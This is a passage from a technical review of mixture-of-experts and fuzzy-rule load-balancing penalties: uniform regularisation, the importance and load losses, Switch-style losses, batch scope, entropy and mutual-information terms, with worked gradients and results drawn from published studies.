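This floor stops one badly matched feature from ruling out a rule, but it would not prevent saturation under a product, since 400 small differences can still multiply into a large one. ADMTSK therefore replaces the product with the Dombi T-norm, another standard way to combine degrees of truth. In its simplest form, with its adjustable parameter set to 1, the firing level is

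$$f_r(x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_d\left(1/\mu_{r,d}(x_d)-1\right)}.$$

The features add up in a denominator instead of an exponent. As in LogTSK, the activations depend on the ratios between the rules' sums, so multiplying every sum by 100 has little effect on the activations once the sums are large.

Shorter rules prevent the problem. Bian, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Multihead Takagi–Sugeno–Kang Fuzzy System*, build many small antecedents from random subsets of the features and train the resulting rules together. Each subset must be small enough to prevent underflow, and there must be enough subsets to cover the original features. *Low-Dimensional Representation-Driven TSK Fuzzy System for Feature Selection* (2025) projects the data into fewer dimensions and learns the firing levels directly, without centres or widths. This removes the long sum, but the rules no longer have antecedents that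 a person could read as conditions on the original features.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, limit each rule to three conditions and remove the competition between rules. In their system, FLARE, each rule adds a learned positive or negative number of points to each class, in proportion to how well the rule's conditions hold. FLARE does not normalise firing levels across rules, so one rule can fire strongly without taking weight from another. On 42 data sets, FLARE scored 7.7 to 12.4 points higher than the other rule learners on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts all classes equally, and about 1 point below tuned gradient-boosted trees. The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the softmax, because FLARE also differs from the other systems in how it selects conditions and averages several trained models.

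## Penalties that push average activation towards equal shares

A uniformity penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the components' average activations, or their loads, move away from equal shares. Its gradient lowers the scores of overused components and raises those of neglected ones, which opposes the feedback that favours an early leader. Researchers in fuzzy systems and neural networks write the penalty in several ways, and two of the best-known versions differ only by a constant factor.

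### Uniform regularisation and its target

Uniform regularisation (UR), which Cui and colleagues proposed for TSK fuzzy classifiers, sums the squared gaps between each rule's average activation and a target $\tau$:

$$U=\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\bar p_r-\tau)^2.$$

The training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy, a penalty on large consequent parameters, and $\lambda U$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. In training, the averages cover one mini-batch.

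The paper gives two values for the target. Its text sets $\tau=1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, while its equation for the full loss uses $1/R$. On the Satellite data, with 6 classes and 20 rules, these are 0.167 and 0.05. The discrepancy has no effect on training, because the average activations always sum to 1:

$$\sum_r(\bar p_r-\tau)^2=\sum_r\bar p_r^2-2\tau\sum_r\bar p_r+R\tau^2=\sum_r\bar p_r^2-2\tau+R\tau^2.$$

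Only the first term depends on the model's parameters, so changing $\tau$ adds a constant to the loss and leaves every parameter's gradient unchanged. For a two-class problem with 20 rules, the target of 1/2 raises $U$ by 4.05 compared with 1/20, but equal shares of 1/20 still minimise it.

This also explains why Cui and colleagues found that UR made the average activations more uniform but did not bring them to $\tau$. Twenty rules cannot each have an average activation of 1/2, because the averages would then sum to 10 instead of 1. The target would matter only if the activations did not have to sum to 1, and it would then also control how strongly the rules fire overall.

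### The importance loss is the same penalty

Shazeer and colleagues had already used an equivalent penalty in 2017. Their *importance loss* is the squared coefficient of variation of the experts' importance, the summed activation $N\bar p_r$. The factor $N$ cancels, because it multiplies both the standard deviation and the mean. The average activations have a mean of $1/R$, so

$$\mathrm{CV}^2=\frac{\frac1R\sum_r\left(\bar p_r-\frac1R\right)^2}{\left(\frac1R\right)^2}=R\sum_r\left(\bar p_r-\frac1R\right)^2=R\,U,$$

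with $U$ evaluated at $\tau=1/R$. An importance loss with weight $w$ is therefore UR with $\lambda=Rw$. Some software divides by $R-1$ instead of $R$ when computing a variance, which changes the constant factor but nothing else.

The same penalty thus appears under two names in the fuzzy and neural literatures. Cui and colleagues cite the 2017 paper for the "rich get richer" effect and present UR as new. Shazeer and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues for an earlier soft constraint on each gate's average over a batch.

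*Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis for Future Tourism Experiences* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model for Persian user reviews. The model's loss includes both the squared coefficient of variation of expert usage, with a weight of 0.011822, and the mean squared gap between usage and $1/R$, with a separate weight. If the usage shares sum to 1, these two terms are proportional, so they act as a single penalty with two weights to tune.

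The two methods can still differ in which activations they average. A fuzzy system runs every rule, so UR has a gradient for every rule on every input. Shazeer and colleagues average the activations after top-$k$ selection, which sets the unselected experts' activations to zero. An expert outside the top $k$ for an input therefore gets no gradient from the importance loss on that input.

### A smooth estimate of load

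Equal importance does not guarantee equal load, so balancing the load requires a second penalty. Load is hard to penalise directly because it is a count, which changes only in jumps and gives back-propagation no useful gradient.

Shazeer and colleagues solve this with the random noise that their gate adds to the scores. For each expert, they calculate the probability that it would be selected if the gate redrew that expert's noise and kept everyone else's:

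$$P_r(x)=\Phi\left(\frac{s_r(x)-h_r(x)}{\nu_r(x)}\right).$$

$s_r$ is the expert's score without noise, $h_r$ is the $k$-th highest noisy score among the other experts, and $\nu_r$ is the standard deviation of the noise. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The sum of $P_r(x)$ over the batch is a smooth estimate of the expert's load. The *load loss* is the squared coefficient of variation of these sums across the experts, multiplied by its own weight.

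If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, with $k=2$, a noise standard deviation of 1 and current noise values of zero, their selection probabilities are 0.98, 0.84, 0.16 and 0.02. The gate does not select the third expert, but the estimate counts it as 0.16 of a selection, and its score gets a gradient. An expert far below the cut-off gets almost no gradient, because the cumulative normal curve is nearly flat there.

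Each loss best balances the quantity it targets. In a layer of 256 experts, the busiest expert had 1.47 times the mean load with only the importance loss, and 1.15 times with only the load loss, each at a weight of 0.2. Since either penalty takes time to act, Shazeer and colleagues also start the gate's weights at zero, which gives all experts roughly equal loads at first.

### Counts multiplied by activations

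Most later language models use a simpler penalty that does not require noise. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, wanted to minimise the mean square of the experts' shares of the load in a 600-billion-parameter translation model. They replaced one of the two factors in each square with the expert's average activation, which does have a gradient. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, adopted this product for top-1 routing:

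$$S=\alpha R\sum_{r=1}^{R}q_r\,\bar p_r.$$

The share $q_r$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $r$, and $\alpha$ is the weight. Papers usually write the sum as $N\sum_i f_iP_i$, where $N$ is the number of experts. The factor $N$ keeps the penalty at $\alpha$ under perfect balance, however many experts there are.

Back-propagation treats the counts as constants, so the gradient of $S$ with respect to $\bar p_r$ is $\alpha Rq_r$. The penalty therefore pushes down the activation of an expert with 70% of the tokens seven times as strongly as that of an expert with 10%. It doesn't directly push any activation up, but the activations must sum to 1, so lowering those of busy experts raises the others. If the load shares equal the average activations, $S$ is $\alpha(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$, but its gradient is half that of $\alpha\,\mathrm{CV}^2$ because the load shares are held constant.

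The value of $S$ is an unreliable measure of balance. It can fall below its balanced value when loads and activations differ, although Fedus and colleagues state that a uniform distribution minimises it. Suppose a gate gives two experts activations of 0.51 and 0.49 on 60% of the tokens, and 0 and 1 on the rest. The load shares are 0.6 and 0.4, while the average activations are 0.306 and 0.694. With $\alpha=1$, $S$ is 0.92, compared with 1 at balance. The gradient still acts to reduce the first expert's load, even though its average activation is smaller.

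The penalty's gradient also depends on whether $\bar p_r$ averages the weights before or after selection. GShard and Switch Transformers average the full softmax before selection, so even an unselected expert gets a gradient from every token. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) describes the same product as the standard remedy, but averages the weights after selection. Under that definition, an expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient from the penalty. With $k=1$, the selected weight is always 1 after rescaling, so the penalty has no gradient for any expert.

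### The gradients for three components

Suppose three components have activations of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on every input, so these are also their averages. For the Switch-style and load losses, suppose the gate sends each input to the component with the highest score. The load loss also assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1 and current noise values of zero. With every weight set to 1, the penalties and their gradients are as follows:

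| Penalty | Value | Gradient for average activations | Gradient for scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR, $\tau=1/3$ | 0.207 | 0.73, −0.27, −0.47 | 0.224, −0.136, −0.088 |
| UR, $\tau=1/2$ | 0.290 | 0.40, −0.60, −0.80 | 0.224, −0.136, −0.088 |
| Importance loss | 0.620 | 2.20, −0.80, −1.40 | 0.672, −0.408, −0.264 |
| Switch-style loss | 2.100 | 3.00, 0, 0 | 0.630, −0.420, −0.210 |
| Load loss | 1.316 | Not applicable | 1.082, −0.820, −0.262 |

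The last column gives the effect of shifting a component's score on all inputs. For every penalty except the load loss, the softmax formula gives this effect as $p_j(c_j-\sum_rp_rc_r)$, where $c_r$ is the gradient for the average activation of component $r$. For the third component under UR, this is $0.1\times(-0.467-0.413)=-0.088$. Changing $\tau$ shifts every $c_r$ by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the shift.

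Every penalty raises the second component's score more than the third's, even though the third is furthest below its equal share. After one gradient step of size 1 on UR, the activations are 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12. All three are closer to one third, but the ratio of the second to the third has risen from 2 to 2.1.

### A weak pull on a starved component

The problem gets worse as a component's average activation approaches zero. If the averages are 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, UR's gradient for the third average activation is −0.66, stronger than before. But its gradient for the third score is only −0.0012, about 76 times weaker than at an activation of 0.1. The penalty reaches the gate through the same softmax as the task loss, so it is also ineffective at bringing a component with near-zero activation back into use.

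How quickly such a component recovers also depends on the others. Suppose its activation is 0.01 and two others split the rest 80 to 20. Under UR alone, with $\lambda=1$ and very small steps, its activation grows by about 13% per unit of time, mostly because the largest component's score falls. If the other two are equal, their scores fall little, and the growth rate is only 1.4%.

A uniformity penalty can therefore level the large components quickly while a nearly dead one stays far below an equal share. This calculation assumes that each component's activation is the same on every input. As with the task gradient, varied inputs and the shape of fuzzy rules can offset part of the slowdown. The penalty should still work best when applied from the start of training, before any component is nearly dead.

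### Which inputs the average covers

A uniformity penalty also depends on how many inputs it averages over. If a batch contains $N$ independently drawn inputs, the expected value of UR on the batch is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{batch}}]=U_{\text{data}}+\frac1N\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_rp_r(x)^2\Big]-\sum_r\bar p_r^2\right),$$

where $U_{\text{data}}$ and the averages on the right cover the whole data distribution. The bracket is zero if the gate gives every input the same activations, and grows as inputs concentrate on different components. A small batch therefore adds a hidden penalty on specialisation.

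With 20 equally used rules and a single winner on each input, this extra term is $0.95/N$, which is 0.059 for a batch of 16 and 0.004 for a batch of 256. With a batch of one, UR is smallest when all rules are equally active on every input.

Cui and colleagues tested batch sizes from 16 to 2,048 on Satellite and found the best accuracy between about 64 and 256. They suggest that small batches give poor estimates of the average firing levels, and that large ones lead to solutions that generalise less well. The test cannot isolate the effect of batch size on UR, because batch size also affects the model's batch normalisation and the noise in the task gradient.

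In language models, the inputs in a batch are far from independent, because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and a device often processes only a few texts at a time. A penalty can average activation over one sequence, over the *micro-batch* on a single device, or over the *global batch* of all sequences that contribute to one parameter update. GShard already computed its penalty separately within local groups of tokens.

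Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, argue that a penalty on micro-batch averages is too strict. If a micro-batch contains only computer code, the penalty pushes the gate to spread the code evenly over all experts, including those better suited to poetry or law. Averaging over the global batch lets some experts take most of the code as long as others take most of the rest.

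This change requires little communication between devices because the penalty multiplies load shares by average activations. Each device needs only one number per expert to know the load shares of the whole global batch. It multiplies these shares by its own average activations, and the mean of the devices' penalties is exactly the global penalty. When the hardware processes a global batch in several rounds, a buffer accumulates each expert's counts across rounds.

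Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 3.4 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096. They varied how many sequences the penalty averaged over and, in some runs, changed this number partway through the 100,000 training steps. The table gives perplexity on held-out text (lower is better).

| Sequences in the average | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
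| 2, then 512 from step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

Most of the gain had appeared by the time the average covered 128 sequences. Switching to the wider average later in training helped less, and even a switch after a tenth of training recovered only about half the difference. Routing patterns that form early evidently persist with or without a penalty.

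In a test by Qiu and colleagues, the variety of the tokens in a wider average, rather than their number, explained nearly all the improvement. They used random tokens from the global batch, but only as many as a micro-batch contains. In a shorter run, perplexity was 8.167 with ordinary micro-batches of four sequences, 8.041 with the random tokens and 8.038 with the global batch. This fits the formula for small batches, in which the extra term is tiny for thousands of independent tokens but not for tokens from a few texts.

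Lowering the weight of the micro-batch penalty did not match the benefit of averaging over the global batch. Perplexity changed only slightly, to 8.154 when the weight was cut from 0.008 to 0.004 and to 8.159 when it was cut to 0.001. Global averages also led to clearer specialisation by subject. Many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas with micro-batch averages none exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics.

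The wider average slows training because individual devices can become overloaded even when the global loads are balanced. In a model with 43 billion parameters, each training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Adding back a micro-batch penalty at 1% of the global penalty's weight reduced this to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity from 5.779 to 5.795, still below the 5.862 reached with the original micro-batch penalty.

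Large models now combine scopes in a similar way. According to Li's survey, Qwen3-235B-A22B balances over the global batch. DeepSeek-V3 balances mainly without a penalty but keeps a very weak sequence-level penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

### A penalty below a minimum share

All the penalties so far discourage any departure from equal use, even when the data justify it. In the earlier example of skewed data, the specialised gate has average activations of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Its UR value is 0.69, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four components. A milder alternative penalises only components that fall below a minimum share.

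Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, uses such a penalty in a model that predicts several possible futures from the same observations. Each future corresponds to a component of a Gaussian mixture, and the penalty is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\rho_{\min}-\bar r_k)^2.$$

Here $K$ is the number of components, $\rho_{\min}$ is the minimum share and $\bar r_k$ is component $k$'s average *responsibility* over the batch. A component's responsibility is its gate weight multiplied by the probability density it assigns to the observed future, rescaled so that the components' values sum to 1. Unlike the gate weight, which is set before the outcome is known, the responsibility also reflects how well the component predicted that outcome.

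With a minimum of 0.05, average responsibilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would incur no penalty. The penalty for the four-component gate on skewed data would be 0.0048, or zero if the minimum were 0.01. Huang describes the term as a weak safeguard against accidentally dead components, which still allows one component to take almost all the probability when the future is clear. Huang recommends disabling or reformulating the term when the aim is to prune unneeded components.

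A component's responsibility depends on its prediction, so the gradient of this penalty can move a neglected component's prediction towards the observed outcomes as well as raise its gate weight. But the responsibility is the output of a softmax, so the gradient still contains a factor close to zero when the component is nearly dead. The squared gap is also small, so at a share of 0.001 and a minimum of 0.05, the gradient with respect to the average responsibility is −0.098, compared with −0.66 under UR with three components.

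### Choosing the weight

A penalty has to be strong enough to offset the leader's advantage. In the earlier example with outputs frozen at 0.2 and 0, the task loss alone drives the first component's activation towards 1. Adding UR creates a balance point where the two gradients cancel. The leader's activation settles at 0.91 with $\lambda=0.1$, 0.54 with $\lambda=1$, and 0.50 with $\lambda=10$. Below $\lambda=0.08$, the penalty slows the collapse but does not stop it.

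In a real model, the advantage varies during training, so researchers choose the weight by experiment. Cui and colleagues selected $\lambda$ from 0.1, 1, 10, 20 and 50 by cross-validation on the training set. The grid did not include zero, so cross-validation could not turn UR off. Fedus and colleagues tried powers of ten from 0.1 down to 0.00001 for $\alpha$ and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the training loss. Teng and colleagues used 0.001.

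These numbers are on different scales. When load shares equal average activations, UR, the importance loss and the Switch-style loss have the same gradient if

$$\lambda=Rw=\frac{R\alpha}{2}.$$

For the 128-expert models that Fedus and colleagues trained, $\alpha=0.01$ corresponds to $\lambda=0.64$. The grid that Cui and colleagues used with 20 rules corresponds to $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 5. Under top-k routing, some definitions count a token once for each expert selected for it, so the load shares sum to $k$ instead of 1. This multiplies the penalty by $k$ for the same nominal weight.

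The exact penalty weight may not matter much once it is large enough. Shazeer and colleagues gave the importance and load losses equal weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 in three otherwise identical models. The busiest expert's load fell from 1.37 to 1.14 and then 1.07 times the mean, while test perplexity stayed between 35.6 and 35.7. Li warns in a survey that too large a weight makes the balancing gradient interfere with language modelling, so a range that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

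## Entropy penalties and their two opposite uses

A uniformity penalty can use entropy instead of squares, because the entropy of the average activation is highest when all components have equal shares. But papers also use the name "entropy regularisation" for two terms that act on each input separately. One raises the per-input entropy, so the gate spreads its weight more evenly across components, and the other lowers it, so the gate concentrates its weight on fewer components.

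$H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the average activation, and $\bar H$ is the mean per-input entropy. The table shows what each term adds to the loss in the three earlier cases with four components. Training favours lower values.

| Term in the loss | Intended effect | Case A (own component) | Case B (same winner) | Case C (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-H(\bar p)$ | Equal use | −1.386 | −0.168 | −1.386 |
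| $-\bar H$ | Softer gate | 0 | −0.168 | −1.386 |
| $+\bar H$ | More decisive gate | 0 | 0.168 | 1.386 |
| $-H(\bar p)+\bar H$ | Equal use and a decisive gate | −1.386 | 0 | 0 |

Only the combination in the last row ranks case A, the specialised gate, above all the others. This combination equals minus the mutual information between input and component. The softening term ranks case A last, below even the collapsed gate in case B.

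### Entropy as a uniformity penalty

Near equal shares, the entropy penalty is almost the same as the squared one. Write each average activation as $\bar p_r=(1+\epsilon_r)/R$, where the deviations $\epsilon_r$ sum to zero. Then

$$\ln R-H(\bar p)=\frac1R\sum_r(1+\epsilon_r)\ln(1+\epsilon_r)\approx\frac{1}{2R}\sum_r\epsilon_r^2=\tfrac12\mathrm{CV}^2,$$

because $(1+\epsilon)\ln(1+\epsilon)\approx\epsilon+\epsilon^2/2$ for small $\epsilon$ and the linear terms cancel. For shares of 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, the entropy falls short of its maximum by 0.01007, and half the squared coefficient of variation is 0.01. An entropy penalty with weight $w$ therefore acts like UR with $\lambda=Rw/2$ when use is nearly equal. It also acts like a Switch-style loss with $\alpha=w$ if load shares match average activations.

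The left-hand side is also the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal shares. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A KL penalty and an entropy penalty on the averages therefore have the same gradient, as *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

The approximation fails when the shares are far from equal. If one of 64 components has the entire share, half the squared coefficient of variation is 31.5, but the entropy shortfall is $\ln 64=4.16$. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similar expansion for a single token in terms of the gate's scores, and warns against extending it to saturated gates for the same reason.

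### The pull on a starved component

The two penalties also differ in how strongly they help a component that has almost no activation. Suppose there is one input, or every input gets the same activations. Gradient descent then raises the score of a component with activation $p$ at the following rates, with the squared penalty scaled to match the entropy penalty near equal use:

$$\text{entropy: } p\left(\ln\tfrac1p-H\right),\qquad \text{squared: } Rp\Big(\sum_r p_r^2-p\Big).$$

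As $p$ approaches zero, the entropy pull shrinks like $p\ln(1/p)$ and the squared pull like $p$. The entropy's slope with respect to the activation itself grows without limit, but the softmax multiplies it by $p$, which shrinks faster. With two components, the rates are:

| Activation | Entropy pull | Squared pull | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.144 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0455 | 0.0194 | 2.3 |
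| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 0.0020 | 3.5 |

With very small steps and no task loss, a component takes about 87 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.1 under the entropy penalty, and about 252 under the squared penalty. The entropy penalty is the better choice for reviving components, but it is still slow.

### Entropy and Switch losses in image classifiers

Pavlitska and colleagues compared an entropy penalty on the averages with the Switch-style loss. They replaced residual blocks in ResNets with mixture layers and trained the networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They were mainly interested in robustness to adversarial attacks, so they trained some models on deliberately perturbed images.

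In a layer with eight experts, the Switch loss left some experts almost unused in both ordinary and adversarial training. The entropy loss spread the test images more evenly across the experts, especially in adversarial training. In a further test, the gate was bypassed and every test image went to one fixed expert. After ordinary training with the Switch loss, at least one expert performed as well alone as the whole mixture. With the entropy loss, none did, which suggests that those experts had specialized.

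The entropy penalty's stronger pull on starved experts may have contributed to this result. The gap could also depend on the weights of the two losses, and the Switch loss has balanced experts in many language models. Like UR, the Switch loss depends only on averages over the batch, so it does not require a softer gate on each input, although Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as encouraging one.

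### Raising per-input entropy

Softening the gate encourages equal use, because the entropy of the average weights is never lower than the mean per-input entropy. This may explain why authors sometimes treat the two goals as one. *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (2026) subtracts the entropy of the gate's weights on each input from the loss "to promote balanced utilization of experts". The paper also argues that the term keeps the weights informative about how the model distributes subgroups of the data. But a strong enough penalty would make the weights equal on every input, so they would carry no information about subgroups.

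The strength of the penalty decides how far this goes. Suppose the components have fixed losses $\ell_r$ on an input, and the gate can choose its weights freely. Minimising $\sum_r p_r\ell_r-wH(p)$ gives

$$p_r=\frac{\exp(-\ell_r/w)}{\sum_j\exp(-\ell_j/w)}.$$

The penalty's weight $w$ therefore acts as a temperature. If one of two components has a loss 0.2 lower than the other's, its best activation is 0.88 with $w=0.1$, 0.55 with $w=1$ and 0.505 with $w=10$. As $w$ grows, the activations approach equality on every input, as in case C. A penalty on the entropy of the average activations does not have this effect when different components are better on different inputs, because a gate that strongly favors one component on each input already satisfies it.

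A softer gate makes more sense when the components are finished models and the aim is to average them. Nabian and Choudhry (2025), in *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling*, trained a gate to combine three existing models that predict air pressure and friction on a car's surface. Without the entropy term, the gate gave one model most of the weight nearly everywhere. With it, the gate gave duplicate copies of a model equal weights, which is sensible because their predictions are identical. The mixture was more accurate than both the plain average and the best single model, so the gate still varied the weights usefully across the car.

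### Lowering per-input entropy

The opposite term rewards a gate for choosing one component, whether or not it is the better one. In the two-component example, the loss becomes $\sum_r p_r\ell_r+wH(p)$, which has a local minimum at each extreme. The better component wins only if its activation starts above $1/(1+e^{0.2/w})$. This threshold is 0.12 with $w=0.1$ and 0.45 with $w=1$, so with a strong penalty the worse component can win by starting only slightly ahead.

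Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, observed such a collapse in a model that processes images and text. Their data contained 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens, and each expert could process only a limited number. An ordinary importance loss came within 0.5% of its minimum when image tokens were perfectly balanced but every text token went unprocessed. Lowering the per-token entropy for text concentrated the gate's probabilities for each token on fewer experts, but sent all the text tokens to one expert. Adding a term that raised the entropy of the gate's average probabilities over text tokens spread them across several experts.

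They switched off this equal-use term once the entropy exceeded a threshold $\tau$. An entropy of $\ln S$ requires at least $S$ experts, so setting $\tau=\ln S$ gives a soft minimum of $S$. The trained models typically used about $S$ experts for text. Like a minimum share, the threshold prevents collapse without requiring equal use.

Mustafa and colleagues also tried more than a hundred combinations of seven auxiliary losses. For each entropy term, the table gives the best ImageNet accuracy among combinations that include it and the best among those that don't. The models were not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

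| Term | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive gate, text | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Equal use, text | 54.3% | 56.2% |
| Decisive gate, images | 56.2% | 53.5% |
| Equal use, images | 56.0% | 56.2% |

These comparisons are between the best models, not averages over matched pairs, but the decisive-gate term appears to help with text and hurt with images, so a sharper gate is not always better. The entropy terms also helped when the two kinds of token were equally common, so imbalance can't be the only reason they help. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) uses the same pair of terms.

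### Mutual information and its blind spot

Other papers maximise mutual information directly. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mod-Squad*, did so for a vision model that learns many tasks at once, with a separate gate for each task. They measured the mutual information between task and expert:

$$I(T;E)=H(E)-H(E\mid T).$$

The first term favours equal use of the experts over all tasks. The second favours using only a few experts for each task, though different images within a task may use different ones. Applying an ordinary balancing penalty to each task separately would push every task to use every expert, which can force an expert to learn conflicting tasks.

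On 13 tasks from the Taskonomy data set, Mod-Squad improved on separate single-task models by an average of 5.6%, compared with 3.3% for M³ViT, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, and 2.8% for an ordinary shared network. Much of Mod-Squad's lead came from also using experts in its attention layers. With experts only in the feed-forward layers, and the same number of parameters and amount of computation as M³ViT, it gained 3.9%. Because expert use was concentrated by task, the model could also be made smaller for each task. Removing the experts that a task used less than 1% of the time cut the model from 201 million parameters to at most 117 million per task, without lowering the average gain.

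*ModuleFormer* (2023) applies the idea to language models, using the mutual information between individual tokens and components. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a later model, DS-MoE, uses the same loss with different weights in its attention and feed-forward layers.

Mutual information has a weakness as a remedy for collapse. The gradient of $-I$ for the score of component $j$ on input $x_n$ is

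$$-\frac{p_j(x_n)}{N}\left[\ln\frac{p_j(x_n)}{\bar p_j}-\sum_r p_r(x_n)\ln\frac{p_r(x_n)}{\bar p_r}\right].$$

Gradient descent thus raises the score of a component that is unusually active on this input compared with its own average. If every input gets the same activations, all the logarithms are zero and so is the gradient. This is true in both case B and case C, so the penalty can amplify differences in activations between inputs only once some exist.

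Suppose the equal-use and decisive-gate terms both use entropy, with weight $a$ on equal use and $b$ on decisiveness. If a gate gives every input the same activations, the penalties spread the activation when $a>b$ and concentrate it further when $a<b$.

### An autoencoder with both terms

Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, used a balance term and also lowered gate entropy in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. They trained it on 350,000 sketches from the QuickDraw data set, divided equally among faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. The experts were decoders that shared one encoder. The model blended the decoders' outputs in training but used only the highest-weighted decoder in testing, so concentrating the gate's weight on one decoder reduced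 the mismatch between training and testing.

The best reconstruction loss was about 15.7, with around seven active experts. A version that assigned each of the five classes to its own expert had a loss of 16.6. The two extra experts could explain part of this gap, but the learned groups also suited the data in ways the labels did not. For example, face-like cats went to the expert for faces. A simple linear classifier could predict the chosen expert from the compressed sketch with 93.4% accuracy, and the class with 85.1%.

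A separate test supports dividing the classes among decoders. One decoder trained on all five classes had a loss of 24.0, while copies of the same network, each trained on a single class with an equally large data set, averaged 18.4.

The study did not compare models with and without the penalties, and about half of the experts stayed inactive. Nikolic and colleagues suspect that the initialisation or the early stages of training caused this. The penalty weights may also have contributed. Their balance term is the number of experts times the mean squared gap from $1/R$, which is the same as UR with target $1/R$. They gave it a weight of 200 and the gate entropy a weight of 400. When experts are used almost equally, a UR weight of 200 corresponds to an entropy weight of $400/R$, so the push towards a decisive gate was $R$ times as strong as the push towards equal use. If the gate treated most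 inputs alike early in training, the combined penalty would have favoured collapse.

Pandey, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Hecto*, used a similar pair of penalties in a text classifier with two experts, a recurrent network that read the words in order and a feed-forward network that received a single summary vector. In one test, removing both penalties changed the split of inputs between the experts from 57:43 to 99.7:0.3, but accuracy fell only from 90.60% to 90.47%.

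The penalties did not always prevent collapse. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, the recurrent expert received 99.93% of the inputs even with both terms. The balance term, with a weight of 0.08 on the sum of squared shares, is stronger than the decisive-gate term, with a weight of 0.05 on gate entropy, when the experts are used about equally. But if the gate treats all inputs alike, the decisive-gate term becomes stronger once the smaller activation falls below about 5%, because its pull fades more slowly. The recurrent expert may also have suited this task better.

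### A proposed threshold for dead experts

Zhang combines a softening term with three other settings into one number that is meant to predict collapse:

$$E=\frac{T\,H}{O+B}.$$

$T$ is the temperature of the gate's softmax, and $H$ is the weight of a term that encourages uncertainty in the gate's choice of expert, not an entropy itself. $O$ is the weight of a signal that trains that choice, and $B$ is the weight of a balancing penalty. Zhang claims that $E\geq0.5$ alone guarantees no dead experts, meaning experts with less than 1% of the use. Zhang first based this claim on 12 experiments, eight in vision and four in language, and later expanded the study to 18, but the results contradict the claim.

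| Data set | Experts | $E$ | Dead experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 0.14, 0.35, 0.44 and 0.65 | 0 by the end of each run |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 0.30 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 0.545 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 16 | 0.545 | 7 at epoch 40, 4 at epoch 80 |
| TinyImageNet | 16 | 1.0 | 7 at epoch 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 32 | 0.545 | 25 at epoch 40 |
| TinyImageNet, three later runs | 16 | 2.29 | 4, 4 and 3 at epoch 99 |

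On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, experts died even when $E$ was more than four times the threshold, though another table in the paper lists no dead experts for the runs at 2.29. On CIFAR-100, all the experts survived at values well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for keeping experts alive. Zhang attributes the TinyImageNet failures to task complexity and proposes adding it to the formula, but that would abandon the claim that $E$ alone is enough.

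Only the CIFAR-10 comparison fits the threshold. Zhang lowered $E$ there by raising $B$ from 0.40 to 0.85, so the comparison tests the balancing penalty, not the entropy term or the temperature. The temperature also falls to 0.3 over the first 30 epochs, so runs that started with $T=3$ and $E=0.545$ spent most of training with $E$ at about 0.05.

The language experiments add little support. Every expert stayed in use, but the model predicted the test text extremely badly, with a perplexity above 33,000 on WikiText-2.

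Zhang also concludes that a high enough $E$ makes balancing penalties unnecessary. But the runs at $E = 0.545$ used such a penalty, and in a separate ablation without it, 12 experts stayed dead for 80 epochs. With the other settings unchanged, removing the penalty would raise $E$ from 0.545 to 2, so the formula predicts a healthier mixture in the case where dead experts stopped recovering.

### Entropy in fuzzy systems

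Cui and colleagues measure per-input entropy in their fuzzy systems but do not penalise it. On the Satellite dataset, they found far fewer inputs with near-zero entropy after adding UR, so more rules contributed to each prediction. UR may have softened the gate by widening neglected rules so that they overlapped more with their neighbours, although it does not require a softer gate.

The entropy formulas apply to any softmax gate, so a TSK system could use all three terms. Only the term that raises per-input entropy directly targets saturation, but its gradient is weakest when the gate is saturated. In the earlier example with activations of 1, $4\times10^{-18}$ and $2\times10^{-9}$, it would raise the third rule's score at a rate of only about $4\times10^{-8}$. Lowering per-input entropy could make a prediction easier to explain by a single rule, but it risks favouring the same rule for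 every input.

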